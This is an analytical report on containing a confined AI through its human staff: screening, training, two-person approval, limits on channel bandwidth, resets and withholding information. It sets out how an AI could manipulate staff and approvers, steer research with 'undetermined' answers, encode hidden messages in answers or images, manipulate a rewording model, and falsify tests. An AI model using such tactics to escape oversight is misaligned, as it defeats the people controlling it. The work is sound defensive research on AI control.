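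The company may also prefer candidates with almost no online profile, so that the AI cannot work out their psychology from what it has read about them, and candidates with unusual backgrounds, who are harder to predict. This fits the 2017 guidelines, which class personal information about the researchers as material that could help an AI plan an attack. Applying these criteria also shrinks the pool of candidates, possibly at the expense of other qualities.

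A behavioural test might screen people better than a questionnaire, but a single test achieves little. The figures from Hydari and colleagues imply that if the university had excluded everybody who clicked on one message, the click rate on the next would have fallen from about 10.6 to 9.3 percent. That reduction of about an eighth is far short of the 68 percent that screening would have to achieve in the second row of the table. A longer record of each person's behaviour would separate people better. But a staff firewall would need a test that resembled persuasion by the AI, and nobody has validated one.

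The whisperer rules also call for rechecking a whisperer's psychological health and commitment to the company's mission every few months, for instance every three. When a whisperer leaves, an interviewer asks about their attitude to AI, their hopes for the future and their loyalty to human values. Most insiders who turn against their organization do so after joining, so repeated checks are at least as important as the initial one.

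The answers are hard to interpret. A staff member who has become more favourable to the AI after three months may be compromised, or may have learned from the evidence that the AI is trustworthy, which is what the organisation put them there to find out. If people can lose their jobs for giving favourable answers, they will learn to give unfavourable ones, and both the screening and the evaluation of the AI will become less reliable. It would help to have a record of each person's views before their first session, and the views of similar employees who have never dealt with the AI, but neither would remove the ambiguity. Martin and Mercer also mention confidential channels through which colleagues can raise concerns about unusual behaviour, which would at least give the organisation evidence other than a person's own account of their opinions.

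### What training achieves

The argument for a small group depends on careful training protecting people. Several large employers have measured whether trained staff do better against real phishing attempts at work, which offers a way to check this.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports one of the most careful trials of phishing training. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them ten different imitation phishing emails over eight monthly rounds. Employees in the first group who clicked on a link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training material, which was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them.

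The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Failure rates differed far more between emails. One about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of its recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. The centre's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just completed it failed as often as people whose training was more than a year out of date.

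The trial also raises doubts about screening by past performance. In the first month 9.7 percent of employees failed, but by the eighth month 56 percent had failed at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven messages and then clicked on the eighth. A good record over a few tests does not mean someone is safe against an attacker who can keep trying, and a confined AI may have many more than eight attempts.

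Other trials had mostly similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Some watched compulsory video lectures, others also did interactive exercises, and a small control group had no training until the study was over. Neither course had a significant effect on how many people clicked on the message or reported it. Hard messages, however, fooled 15.0 percent of people, compared with 7.0 percent for easy ones.

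*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, half of whom saw a training page when they clicked on a phishing message. More people clicked on two or more messages in the trained half (801) than in the untrained half (647).

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the main contrary result, from a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies. Anyone who fell for a message had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent to 4.2 percent. This could mean that training works when people cannot skip it, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Messages vary a lot in difficulty, so some of the fall may be due to which messages went out in which month.

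A staff firewall might do better than these companies did. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. An organisation with five AI-facing staff could train each one for weeks. People who completed an interactive exercise had about 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test, although more careful employees may have been more likely to finish. AI-facing staff can also give the AI their full attention, while someone who clicks on a phishing link is usually busy with something else.

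Intensive training has a poor record with the people who need it most. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five tests took a demanding compulsory course and still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards. Training will probably help a little, but a more skilled persuader will probably cancel the benefit, since the quality of the deception mattered much more than the training in both American trials.

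The trial by Rozema and Davis also gives a reason to prefer larger groups. For each type of message within each training group, they checked whether somebody reported the message before anybody clicked on it, and this happened in 36 to 55 percent of cases. One alert person can protect the rest if the organisation acts on the report quickly. With only five AI-facing staff, there are fewer people to notice that something is wrong.

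### Training against an AI in particular

Phishing courses teach people to spot signs of fraud, such as a suspicious web address. A persuasive AI might show no such signs, so the staff who talk to it would need different training.

The simplest option is a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group was also told that particular AI's motives. The paper reports that a brief intervention helps, which is useful for a firewall because developers could give only a general warning about a confined AI. The benefit may fade with daily contact, however.

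A more ambitious approach is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in 1961. The trainer exposes people to weakened versions of the arguments they will meet so that they can prepare defences. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that people need to experience these systems' failures directly because facts about them are not enough. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which inoculation also protected people against arguments the training had not covered. This matters for a staff firewall because nobody can predict what a new AI will argue.

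But inoculation strengthens beliefs that people already hold, and staff who talk to the AI are supposed to revise theirs when it gives them good evidence. If training makes them resist everything the AI says, they are safe from its influence but not much use as evaluators. It is probably better to teach them to check claims away from the AI before believing or rejecting them.

The organisation also has to measure whether staff resist manipulation as well as whether they recognise it, because a trainee who gets full marks for recognising it could still give in. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that records separately whether people notice a manipulative message and whether they choose the option the AI favours. Practice may also make people more vulnerable. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who engaged with the training page after a click were more likely to click again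 than those who dismissed it, and they suspect that making mistakes without consequences emboldens people. This effect largely disappeared when the page explained the emotions and mental shortcuts that the message had exploited, or urged people to report suspicious messages. For AI-facing staff, this favours drills that end in a definite action, such as stopping the session and calling a supervisor.

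Most of these studies recruit ordinary users. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tests whether playing the part of a language model being trained helps people resist persuasion, and fewer than 1 percent of its participants described themselves as AI engineers or researchers. Specialists might be harder to fool, or they might be easier to fool because they trust their own judgement too much.

### Time limits and breaks

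The whisperer rules limit staff to less than one message every four minutes and require an hour's break after each hour of contact. In an eight-hour day, this allows four hours with the AI and fewer than 60 messages. The rules limit daily contact but not the total. At that rate, five people would complete 1,000 hours of contact in 50 working days, or 200 hours each. If each hour with the AI adds more risk than the one before, the organisation also needs a limit on each person's total hours.

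Short breaks are useful mainly because tired or overloaded people judge badly. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which a heavy mental load made people much worse at detecting phishing. A break also gives staff a chance to check a claim before the conversation moves on. An hour's break is unlikely to undo persuasion that has already happened, because in the persuasion experiments a good part of the effect remained after a month.

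### Rotation

The argument for rotation is that longer absences might let the AI's influence fade. Suppose five people each work ten stints of 20 hours, and the time between stints completely erases the effect of earlier ones. In the model, this is the same as having fifty people work 20 hours each. With a = 1.5, the chance of a compromise falls from 13.2 to 4.4 percent. Real absences would reduce it by less, because some of the influence would remain.

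With a = 0.5, the same arithmetic raises the chance from 6.8 to 20.0 percent. This would happen if staff learn to resist the AI and lose the skill while they are away. Security knowledge seems to fade. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level four or five months after training, and another in which the improvement lasted only a month. Staff who return from a long absence should therefore repeat their training before they talk to the AI again.

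An organisation can also rotate staff by bringing in new people, but newcomers bring their own risks. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during hiring periods but were the victims in about a quarter of successful phishing attempts. Replacing people also adds to the number of former AI-facing staff, whom the whisperer rules would never allow to move to another job in the company. Bringing the same people back after a rest avoids both problems.

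The organisation loses knowledge with either form of rotation. Someone who has spent 200 hours with an AI may notice that today's answer contradicts one from six weeks ago, or that its manner has changed since the last round of training, but someone in their first 20 hours will not. Good notes can pass on some of this knowledge, but if they quote the AI at length, the time a newcomer spends reading them should count towards the newcomer's contact hours.

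## Separating the people who talk to the AI from the power to act

Screening, training and shorter hours reduce the risk that the AI will compromise someone at the terminal, but they don't eliminate it. The next safeguard limits what a compromised person can do by ensuring that no one who talks to the AI holds release authority.

The second half of this rule is easy to overlook. If a director who can connect the AI to the internet joins a session out of curiosity, one person both listens and decides, as in Yudkowsky's game. Reading raw transcripts has a similar effect. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) proposes that no single person should have the authority to let the AI out, and that a group should discuss any communication with it. This divides the power among several people but exposes all of them to what the AI writes.

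*The AI Box Box* attributes the gatekeeper's weakness in the role-play games to proximity to failure, isolation and unclear goals. It proposes that the person who questions the AI should have no power to release it, and should afterwards make a brief statement to a gatekeeping committee. The proposal would also impair the long-term memory of everyone involved, so that the questioner could not later act on the AI's suggestions. No organisation could reasonably impair its employees' memory, but the rest of the proposal is ordinary committee procedure.

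### What the AI-facing staff cannot do

The rules deny model whisperers three kinds of access. Whisperers cannot write code for the company's infrastructure, because they could then alter the software that confines the AI. They cannot change permissions, because they could give the AI or an accomplice access to other systems. They cannot access the model's weights, because they could copy the AI and carry it out of the building. Access to the weights is probably the most dangerous of the three, since a company can withdraw a permission but may never recover a copy.

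A whisperer who gains access to the infrastructure or the weights, or who tries to get around the limits on messages, loses the position within 24 hours. The company reviews everyone's access every three months. That may not be often enough because, as Martin and Mercer point out, insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. An automatic daily check of what each account can open would take little effort.

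A list of forbidden actions will always be incomplete, since an action that frees the AI can look harmless. It is safer to list the few things staff may do and forbid everything else. Turchin recommends similar rules, with written codes governing everything an operator does and a ban on carrying unauthorised disks in or out.

### Pairs and approvers

The whisperer rules put two people in every session. This makes a deliberate breach harder, because neither can plug in a device without the other seeing. One may also notice that the other has started to take the AI's side. But both read the same messages, so an argument that convinces one may well convince the other.

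The rules also require the two to differ widely in background, gender and ethnicity, presumably because an approach that works on one may fail on the other. No experiment has tested this. Whether flattery works may depend heavily on the listener, but whether an argument full of facts works probably depends on the listener less. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead over human persuaders to the amount of information it supplied, so differences in expertise may matter more. For example, a statistician might catch a false claim that two security engineers from different countries would both miss.

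In the strictest form, the two people cannot talk to each other directly. One writes to the AI, and the other reads each answer and approves it before the writer sees it. The approver can hold back a message that flatters the writer or asks for a favour, and if the AI wins the writer over, the writer cannot persuade the approver.

The approver reads every answer, including the ones that are too manipulative to pass on, so the approver is also AI-facing and should have no release authority either. Separating the partners also prevents them from comparing notes and discovering that both had noticed something odd. A supervisor could partly make up for this by collecting their notes separately and comparing them.

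Turchin proposes giving every operator a supervisor, much as air traffic controllers watch over pilots. He also proposes delaying the operators' actions to give people time to think, and using a simple AI system to watch the operators for changes in emotion or attempts to reach forbidden data. A supervisor who watches the staff but never reads the AI's messages is a useful addition to a pair, because the AI can influence that supervisor only through the staff.

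### The two-person rule in practice

Banks and armed forces have long used arrangements like these. In a bank, separation of duties means the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Under the armed forces' two-person rule for nuclear weapons, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people must know enough to recognise a wrong step by the other.

In a well-known case aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, a second officer's judgement seems to have mattered. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The captain then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff,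 and decided to surface instead.

Other veterans dispute parts of Orlov's account, and it is unclear whether the captain formally needed Arkhipov's consent. If the account is broadly right, it probably helped that Arkhipov did not owe his position to the captain and could argue with him face to face. The rule against paired whisperers talking to each other would prevent that kind of argument.

Turchin's example of a failure is Edward Snowden, who copied many classified files from the US National Security Agency and gave them to journalists in 2013. He was a systems administrator and could copy files without a second person's approval. Afterwards the agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators.

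The NSA also told Congress in 2014 that a colleague had typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden denies stealing passwords. If the agency's account is correct, he got past a restriction on his own access by asking a colleague for a favour. Staff who talk to the AI but have no permissions could ask for a similar favour from someone who has them.

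Turchin draws a more hopeful example from aviation. He writes that pilots typically make several mistakes an hour, but accidents happen only about once in a million flights because the second pilot and other layers of protection catch the mistakes. This comparison is too favourable to a staff firewall, because an AI could choose arguments to persuade both the person who talks to it and the person with the power to act, whereas pilots don't design their mistakes to get past the second pilot.

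### When both approvers fail together

Suppose two people must approve any release, and each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance that both people are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A second approver would then make a wrongful release 20 times less likely.

Engineers who work on the reliability of nuclear power plants know that this multiplication can mislead. A plant may have two cooling pumps in case one breaks, but a flood can stop both. The beta-factor model allows for such shared causes. It divides each component's chance of failure, p, into a shared part, βp, which makes all the components fail together, and an individual part, (1 − β)p. The chance that both of two components fail is then approximately:

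βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 5 percent and one-fifth of the risk is shared (β = 0.2), the result for two approvers is:

0.05 × 0.2 + (0.05 × 0.8)² = 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116

This is 1.16 percent, over four times the figure for independent approvers. Nobody has measured p or β for people who deal with a confined AI, so these numbers are only an example. But they show that a modest amount of shared risk can remove most of the benefit of a second approver.

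A single AI that talks to both approvers can steer them towards the same decision, one that serves its aims. It may not need to talk to both, because one good argument can reach them by different routes. For example, the AI could offer a plausible proof that one of its restrictions is corrupting the test results. Two conscientious approvers could each read the proof, find no mistake and agree to lift the restriction. Keeping them from speaking to each other would not help, since each would have reached the same conclusion alone.

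Shared causes can also come from the organisation. The approvers may have had the same training, or work for a manager who wants the tests finished. If the second approver knows that the first has already agreed, the second may check less carefully. Asking each to record a decision before learning the other's would remove that influence.

The comparison with pumps probably understates the shared risk. Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, and a flood does not search for weaknesses that two pumps share. A capable AI might search for arguments that persuade both approvers, and the share of arguments that work on both may grow as the AI improves. The best way to reduce β is therefore to keep the AI's messages away from the people who approve a release.

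### Would a longer chain help?

Another proposal is to increase the number of people the AI must convince. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI cannot be sure of persuading people and risks detection if it tries. They think requiring several people to authorise an action would make persuasion even harder. The table applies the same example to longer chains.

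| People who must approve | Chance all are compromised if independent | Chance if one-fifth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.006% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.000% |

Each extra approver reduces the risk 20-fold if the approvers are independent. When part of the risk is shared, the third approver makes little difference and the fifth almost none, because the total risk cannot fall below the shared 1 percent. Halving the shared fraction to one-tenth would reduce the risk to about 0.7 percent with only two approvers, which is lower than a chain of any length in the right-hand column can reach.

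The model overstates the risk from a shared cause by assuming that it compromises everybody at once. An argument that convinces two engineers may not convince a lawyer, so a longer chain of people with different knowledge would do better than the right-hand column suggests. Babcock and colleagues similarly recommend combining different types of software containment, because methods of the same type tend to have the same weaknesses. A fifth person who runs a different kind of test adds more protection than one who reads the same document as the others.

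An organisation could also roughly measure the shared risk. Babcock and colleagues suggest testing redundant supervision with varied drills. Managers could send approvers fabricated requests for release and count how often two approvers accept the same bad request. If that happens much more often than their individual error rates predict, their errors are not independent. The drills would probably understate the danger, because the people who write them may be less persuasive than the AI.

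Longer chains of approvers also block more legitimate requests. If each approver independently refuses 10 percent of legitimate requests by mistake, two approvers would both accept 81 percent of them, but five would all accept only 59 percent. Babcock and colleagues warn that researchers who find a container too restrictive may break something essential to its security to get around the restrictions.

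Vermeer and Heitzenrater also recommend enforcing the rule mathematically with shared-secret schemes, in which software divides the key that unlocks the AI's restrictions among several people. In Adi Shamir's 1979 version, the key is the point where a secret curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it and reveal the key, but two points leave every possible key equally likely, so one colleague doing a favour cannot get around the scheme.

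An organisation might give shares to five people and require any three of them, so that it can still act when someone is ill. But the AI then needs to win over only the three most susceptible people. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is about 0.12 percent, roughly nine times the chance that all three members of a fixed group are.

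The strongest argument for a longer approval chain is that it makes an AI's attempt at manipulation more likely to be detected. The AI must convince everyone in the chain, but one person reporting the attempt may be enough to stop it. This depends on someone recognising the manipulation. An approver has no reason to report a request that looks honest, gives good reasons and carries the signatures of trusted colleagues.

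### Decisions that depend on reports

If the people with authority to release the AI never talk to it, they must learn about it from those who do. The AI can therefore influence their decisions through the people it talks to, even if nobody breaks a rule.

Suppose a team tests a confined AI for two months, finds it honest and helpful, and sends a board a report that recommends relaxing the limits on the AI's messages. The board's members, who have never seen the AI's output, read the report, ask sensible questions and agree. If the AI behaved well only to obtain this result, it has influenced the board even though everyone followed the procedure. Martin and Mercer distinguish insiders who do harm deliberately from those who do it unwittingly, and this team's members would be unwitting.

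The board may provide little protection. If there is a 5 percent chance that the AI has misled the team, and the board follows nine out of ten favourable reports, the chance of a wrongful decision is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent, which is only a tenth lower than it would be without the board. Adding members would hardly help if they all read the same report, because one misleading report could mislead them all.

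*The AI Box Box* limits the questioner to a brief statement, which leaves less room for the AI's own arguments but also gives the committee less to check. Even a statement as short as "The AI seems safe" may be the message the AI wants the committee to receive.

The problem may get worse as the team gains experience. Martin and Mercer warn that people may trust a language model too much if it is right most of the time, and so miss one very damaging falsehood. A board could make the same mistake about its staff. Forty accurate reports on minor questions would make the forty-first more convincing, but they would not show that the team could resist the AI when advising on whether to release it, where the AI has the most reason to mislead them.

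*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues more generally that a person who acts on what the AI says is in effect its arms and legs. Developers therefore lose the safety of confinement if they use the AI by letting it affect the world. This applies to a board that acts on a report as much as to someone at the terminal. The argument is a good reason to doubt that separating contact from power could ever make a useful AI harmless.

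Some uses of the AI are more dangerous than others, which the objection overlooks. If the AI writes a mathematical proof, a separate program can check it, so it matters little whether the staff have come to like the AI. But no program can verify a recommendation to trust the AI more in that way. The organisation can therefore let reports from AI-facing staff settle some questions, but not what the AI may do next.

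For that question, the board needs evidence that did not come through the staff who talk to the AI. It could use results from tests that other people wrote and ran, or commission a second team that has not seen the first team's conclusions. Even this evidence would not be fully independent, because an AI that recognises both sets of tests could behave well in both. Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe AI to have a motive to falsify tests so that researchers think it is safe.

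The board could also treat favourable and unfavourable reports differently. Any member of the AI-facing staff could have a session stopped or a restriction tightened immediately, but favourable reports alone would never be enough to loosen a restriction. A compromised staff member could still conceal a danger, but could not get the AI released just by praising it. However, the organisation would lose some of what it wanted to learn from the staff, because their favourable judgements would count for less even when they were right.

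## Limiting what passes between the AI and the staff

A board that is wary of reports from AI-facing staff can also limit what the AI sends to those staff. The organisation can limit what the staff tell the AI too, because an AI that knows little about them has less to use against them.

### Questions with very short answers

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol for questioning a superintelligent AI. He hoped it would delay the dangers while people benefited from the answers. Staff would ask only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would only delay the cure by three years.

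If exactly one of the two cures works, a scientist who tossed a coin would need four and a half years on average. One word from an honest AI would cut this to three years, and one word from a hostile AI would raise it to six. Since the possible gain and loss are both a year and a half, asking the AI seems worthwhile if it is more likely to be honest than not.

The bargain depends on the two options differing only in whether they work. If one treatment has a delayed side effect that only the AI can foresee, a hostile AI would select that treatment every time, whereas a coin toss would select it half the time. Yampolskiy suggests having a group of experts review each question, but they could not spot a danger that only the AI knows about.

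Few important questions have two acceptable answers that people could also find for themselves. The rule also becomes harder to keep as the AI proves useful, because after a hundred good answers the staff will want to ask for its reasons and will have a reasonable argument for relaxing the rule a little.

### How much information the channel can carry

A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the AI may also reply "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so 100 answers carry at most about 158 bits.

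Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character. Claude Shannon estimated this by having people guess a text letter by letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters including spaces, so it carries around 3,000 bits, or between 1,800 and 3,900 using Shannon's bounds. The AI would need about 1,900 three-way answers to convey as much as one page.

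| What the staff receive | Most it can carry | What they could learn if the AI is honest |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | Which of two known options to try first |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 20 bits | Which item to choose from a list of a million |
| 100 three-way answers | 158 bits | How accurate the AI is on one type of question |
| A 500-word page | About 3,000 bits | A new hypothesis and the reasons for it |
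| 60 messages of 300 words | About 108,000 bits | Detailed explanations, with replies to follow-up questions |

Staff can learn a lot from 20 bits if they can supply a list of options. A chemist with a million numbered compounds can ask whether the best one is in the first half, keep asking the same about the half that remains, and reach a single compound after 20 answers. But the AI can only choose from the chemist's list, so it cannot propose a compound that nobody has thought of or point out that the chemist is testing for the wrong property.

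Short answers are also enough for some tests of the AI itself. If it answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy on similar questions is probably between about 83 and 94 percent. The score does not show whether the AI got the other ten wrong on purpose. To investigate that, evaluators would want to read its reasoning or question it further, which requires a much wider channel.

The rules for model whisperers have a gap, because they allow fewer than 60 messages a day but do not limit their length. Sixty answers, each chosen from three options, carry 95 bits in total, while 60 messages of 300 words carry over a thousand times as much. Limiting length matters at least as much as limiting frequency. The slowed-down AI persuader that only matched coached debaters was under both limits.

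Bits measure the amount of information, not its importance. The answer to "Is it safe to connect this AI to the network?" is a single bit, but a wrong "yes" could do more damage than a thousand pages about chemistry. The organisation therefore has to control which questions the staff ask as well as how long the answers are.

### Steering people with "undetermined"

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an AI that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" could still steer research, even by repeatedly answering "undetermined". For example, a team might have eight ideas for inspecting an AI's internal workings but time to try only two. The team asks the AI whether each idea is likely to work. The AI answers "undetermined" to the ideas that would expose its real aims and "yes" to two harmless ones. The team tries those two and finds nothing wrong.

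A false answer of "undetermined" is hard to detect because the AI has only claimed not to know something. Staff can include questions they know the AI can answer, and become suspicious if it says "undetermined" to those. But a careful AI would answer them honestly and pretend not to know only on the few questions that affect its prospects.

Ignoring the advice some of the time would help. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an AI that recommends research projects for funding. They suggest funding both its choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. The team with eight ideas could similarly try one of the AI's suggestions and one idea picked at random. This would halve the number of recommendations the team could follow, but it would prevent the AI from ruling out any line of research entirely.

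The AI could also use a series of answers as a code. A hundred three-way answers could encode about 26 words of English, though a reader would have to know the code. According to the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, Yampolskiy proposed securely shuffling the answers. A program outside the AI's control could collect a batch of answers and release them in random order, which would scramble any message that depended on their sequence.

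Shuffling works best when the answers are separated from their questions. Someone who reads a hundred shuffled, unlabelled yes-or-no answers learns only how many were "yes", which is less than seven bits of information. However, the staff can't use the individual answers either. If each answer stays attached to its question, the staff can use it, but an accomplice who knows the original order of the questions can also reconstruct the message. Shuffling defends against hidden codes but does not protect against a false or evasive answer to an important question.

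### When small limits add up

Armstrong and O'Rourke analyse a "low-bandwidth oracle", which may choose only from a list of answers that its developers believe to be safe. The developers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. The AI must also maximise only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

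Using several AIs creates the same problem. Suppose five bits is the longest message that developers consider safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. They could ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if the staff can check the first half before they request the second, but if they can only check the complete answer, each AI could supply half of a dangerous message.

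This matters for a staff firewall because people share what the AI tells them. If five staff members each receive 20 bits and then discuss them, the group has received 100 bits. An organisation that believes 20 bits is the safe amount should apply that limit to the whole group. But nobody knows how to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, and it presumably gets shorter as the AI becomes more capable.

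Turchin proposes limiting the number of questions the AI is asked. If an AI has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster each time it answers, it has about a 90 percent chance of answering 1,000 questions without causing one. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same for every question, even as the AI learns. To use fewer questions, Turchin also proposes asking the AI once for a program that searches for life-extending drugs. This takes only one question, but a long program can carry more information than 1,000 answers chosen from three options, and running it lets the AI's output affect the world directly.

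### Restricting the form of the output

An organisation that needs more than a few bits can allow longer messages and restrict their form. Text alone is a good starting point, as in the whisperer proposal, because an image can hide a lot of information. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million brightness values. The AI could change the last binary digit of each value without any visible effect, and so hide as much information as a thousand pages of English contain.

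Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to remove such hidden messages. A program could replace those last digits with random ones before anyone receives the image. This would destroy a message meant for an accomplice or another computer, but it would not change what people see in the picture, which is more likely to influence the staff.

Another option is to allow the AI to output only mathematical proofs, computer code and scientific text. A language model produces its output in small pieces, and software can block any piece that would break fixed grammatical rules. Some of these three kinds of output give much more protection than others.

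- **Proofs** are the safest if the staff see only a checking program's verdict, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means.
- **Code** can contain ordinary sentences in its comments and in the names of its variables. Software can strip these out, but the code then becomes harder for people to understand and they are more likely to miss a deliberate flaw.
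- **Scientific text** offers little protection from persuasion. A paper that argues for removing one of the AI's restrictions is still scientific text.

The whisperer proposal requires a weaker model to reword the AI's output, which can break hidden codes but leaves arguments intact. The weaker model may also change the meaning of a technical answer it doesn't fully understand. Staff who notice something odd will want to see the original, and reading it bypasses the restriction.

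The AI might also manipulate the weaker model, for example by including instructions in its text to copy certain passages word for word. The proposal therefore rules out training either model on the users' reactions to reworded text. This seems wise, because such training would reward the AI for finding whatever still influences people after the rewording.

### Resetting the AI

The AI can use what it learns from the staff to make its later messages more effective. Resetting it to a saved state erases its memory of the people it has just dealt with, so it can't use what it learned from one staff member on the next.

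*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* examines an extreme version, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the AI can only answer yes-or-no questions and its operators reset it. The chapter concludes that the AI might in principle get a dangerous message out, but that it is unclear whether it could in practice. Much depends on whether the AI can hide that it is answering dishonestly.

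The reset AI does not remember the plan, but each copy starts from the same state and might work out the same plan again. Each copy would then use its answer to send one part of the message, regardless of the true answer to the question. On average, half of the yes-or-no answers in such a message would be false.

The staff can catch an AI that encodes a message in its answers, because some of those answers must be false. Suppose the staff can check one answer in ten and the AI cannot tell which. A 20-bit message requires about ten false answers, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A 100-bit message requires about 50, and the chance rises above 99 percent. In practice the AI would also make honest mistakes, and the staff might take a lie for one.

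Resets can fail because the staff remember earlier sessions. If someone writes, "Yesterday you recommended the second compound, and it worked", they have told the AI something the reset was supposed to erase. To prevent this completely, the staff would have to write every question before seeing any answers. They then couldn't follow up on surprising answers, which are often the most important ones in an evaluation.

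Frequent resets also hide behaviour that appears only over time. An AI that becomes deceptive after three weeks of continuous work will look honest if every test lasts an hour. An organisation that plans to use the AI for long tasks must at some point test it without resets, and accept that the AI will learn about the people running the test.

### Hiding the staff from the AI

A reset does not limit what the AI learns during a session. People reveal a lot through their vocabulary, spelling and manner, so the whisperer proposal would have a weaker model reword the staff's messages too, making it harder for the AI to tell them apart. The AI could still infer something from the subject matter, because someone who asks detailed questions about cryptography is probably a security specialist.

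Besides personal information about the researchers, Babcock and colleagues consider keeping the AI from seeing books on psychology, negotiation, salesmanship and computer security, and manuals for the hardware and software it runs on. A more capable AI might learn about people from novels and about its surroundings from physics. It might also discover some of this by experiment.

Babcock and colleagues think hiding information is more practical here than in ordinary computer security because developers control everything the AI learns from. That was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of internet text, which include psychology textbooks and the published work of AI researchers. They can filter out some of it, but they can't read it all to check what remains. Babcock and colleagues themselves warn that researchers may accidentally include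 sensitive material in a larger dataset.

It is also unclear how much a clever AI needs to be told. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from very little data. They contrast this with the view of Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that knowledge has to be acquired gradually through a great deal of observation. Removing a few books could delay the AI considerably if George is right, but would achieve little if Yudkowsky is.

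Hiding information from an AI conflicts with value learning, another safety project, which means programming an AI to learn what people value and act accordingly. The AI needs evidence about human preferences to do this, and the same evidence would help it manipulate people. For example, an AI that learns how much parents care about their children has learned something essential about human values, but also what to threaten or promise a parent.

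Babcock and colleagues hope that some selection of data might be enough for research on value learning but too little for the AI to manipulate people. They don't identify one, and they expect value learning to make hiding information less effective as a protection, so that developers will need other safeguards. Developers could partly solve the problem by teaching the AI from the preferences of many anonymous strangers and excluding anything about the staff. The AI would still learn how people in general respond to flattery or fear, but it would know less about what would work on the person at the terminal.

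### Light, medium and heavy containment

The most reliable restrictions tend to be the most burdensome, and Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into three grades by this tradeoff. The table also lists their suggestions for keeping information from the AI at each grade.

| Grade | Standard | Examples | Information kept from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient enough for researchers who don't expect a human-level AI | Virtual machines, network firewalls and software that limits what a program can access | A filter removes sensitive material from the training data |
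| Medium | Adds cost, but keeps it within the same order of magnitude | Independent supervision tested by drills, and specialised hardware | The AI keeps nothing about its researchers between runs, or deals only with a virtual environment |
| Heavy | Strong theoretical reason to believe that even a superintelligence could not get around it | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers, computation on encrypted data, or a data centre in a very inaccessible place | The entire AI runs inside a virtual world that provably reveals nothing significant about the real one |

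Light containment is mainly for groups that might make a breakthrough without noticing it immediately. Babcock and colleagues think light containment is unlikely to hold a superintelligent AI. They also doubt whether anyone could obtain the proof that the heaviest form of information hiding requires.

They expect competition to rule out heavy containment, because a developer that receives only a few yes-or-no answers from its AI, or runs it many times more slowly under encryption, will fall behind rivals without those limits. Responsible researchers might accept medium containment because its burdens are manageable. Competition therefore pushes developers towards measures that nobody can show are adequate for the most capable systems.

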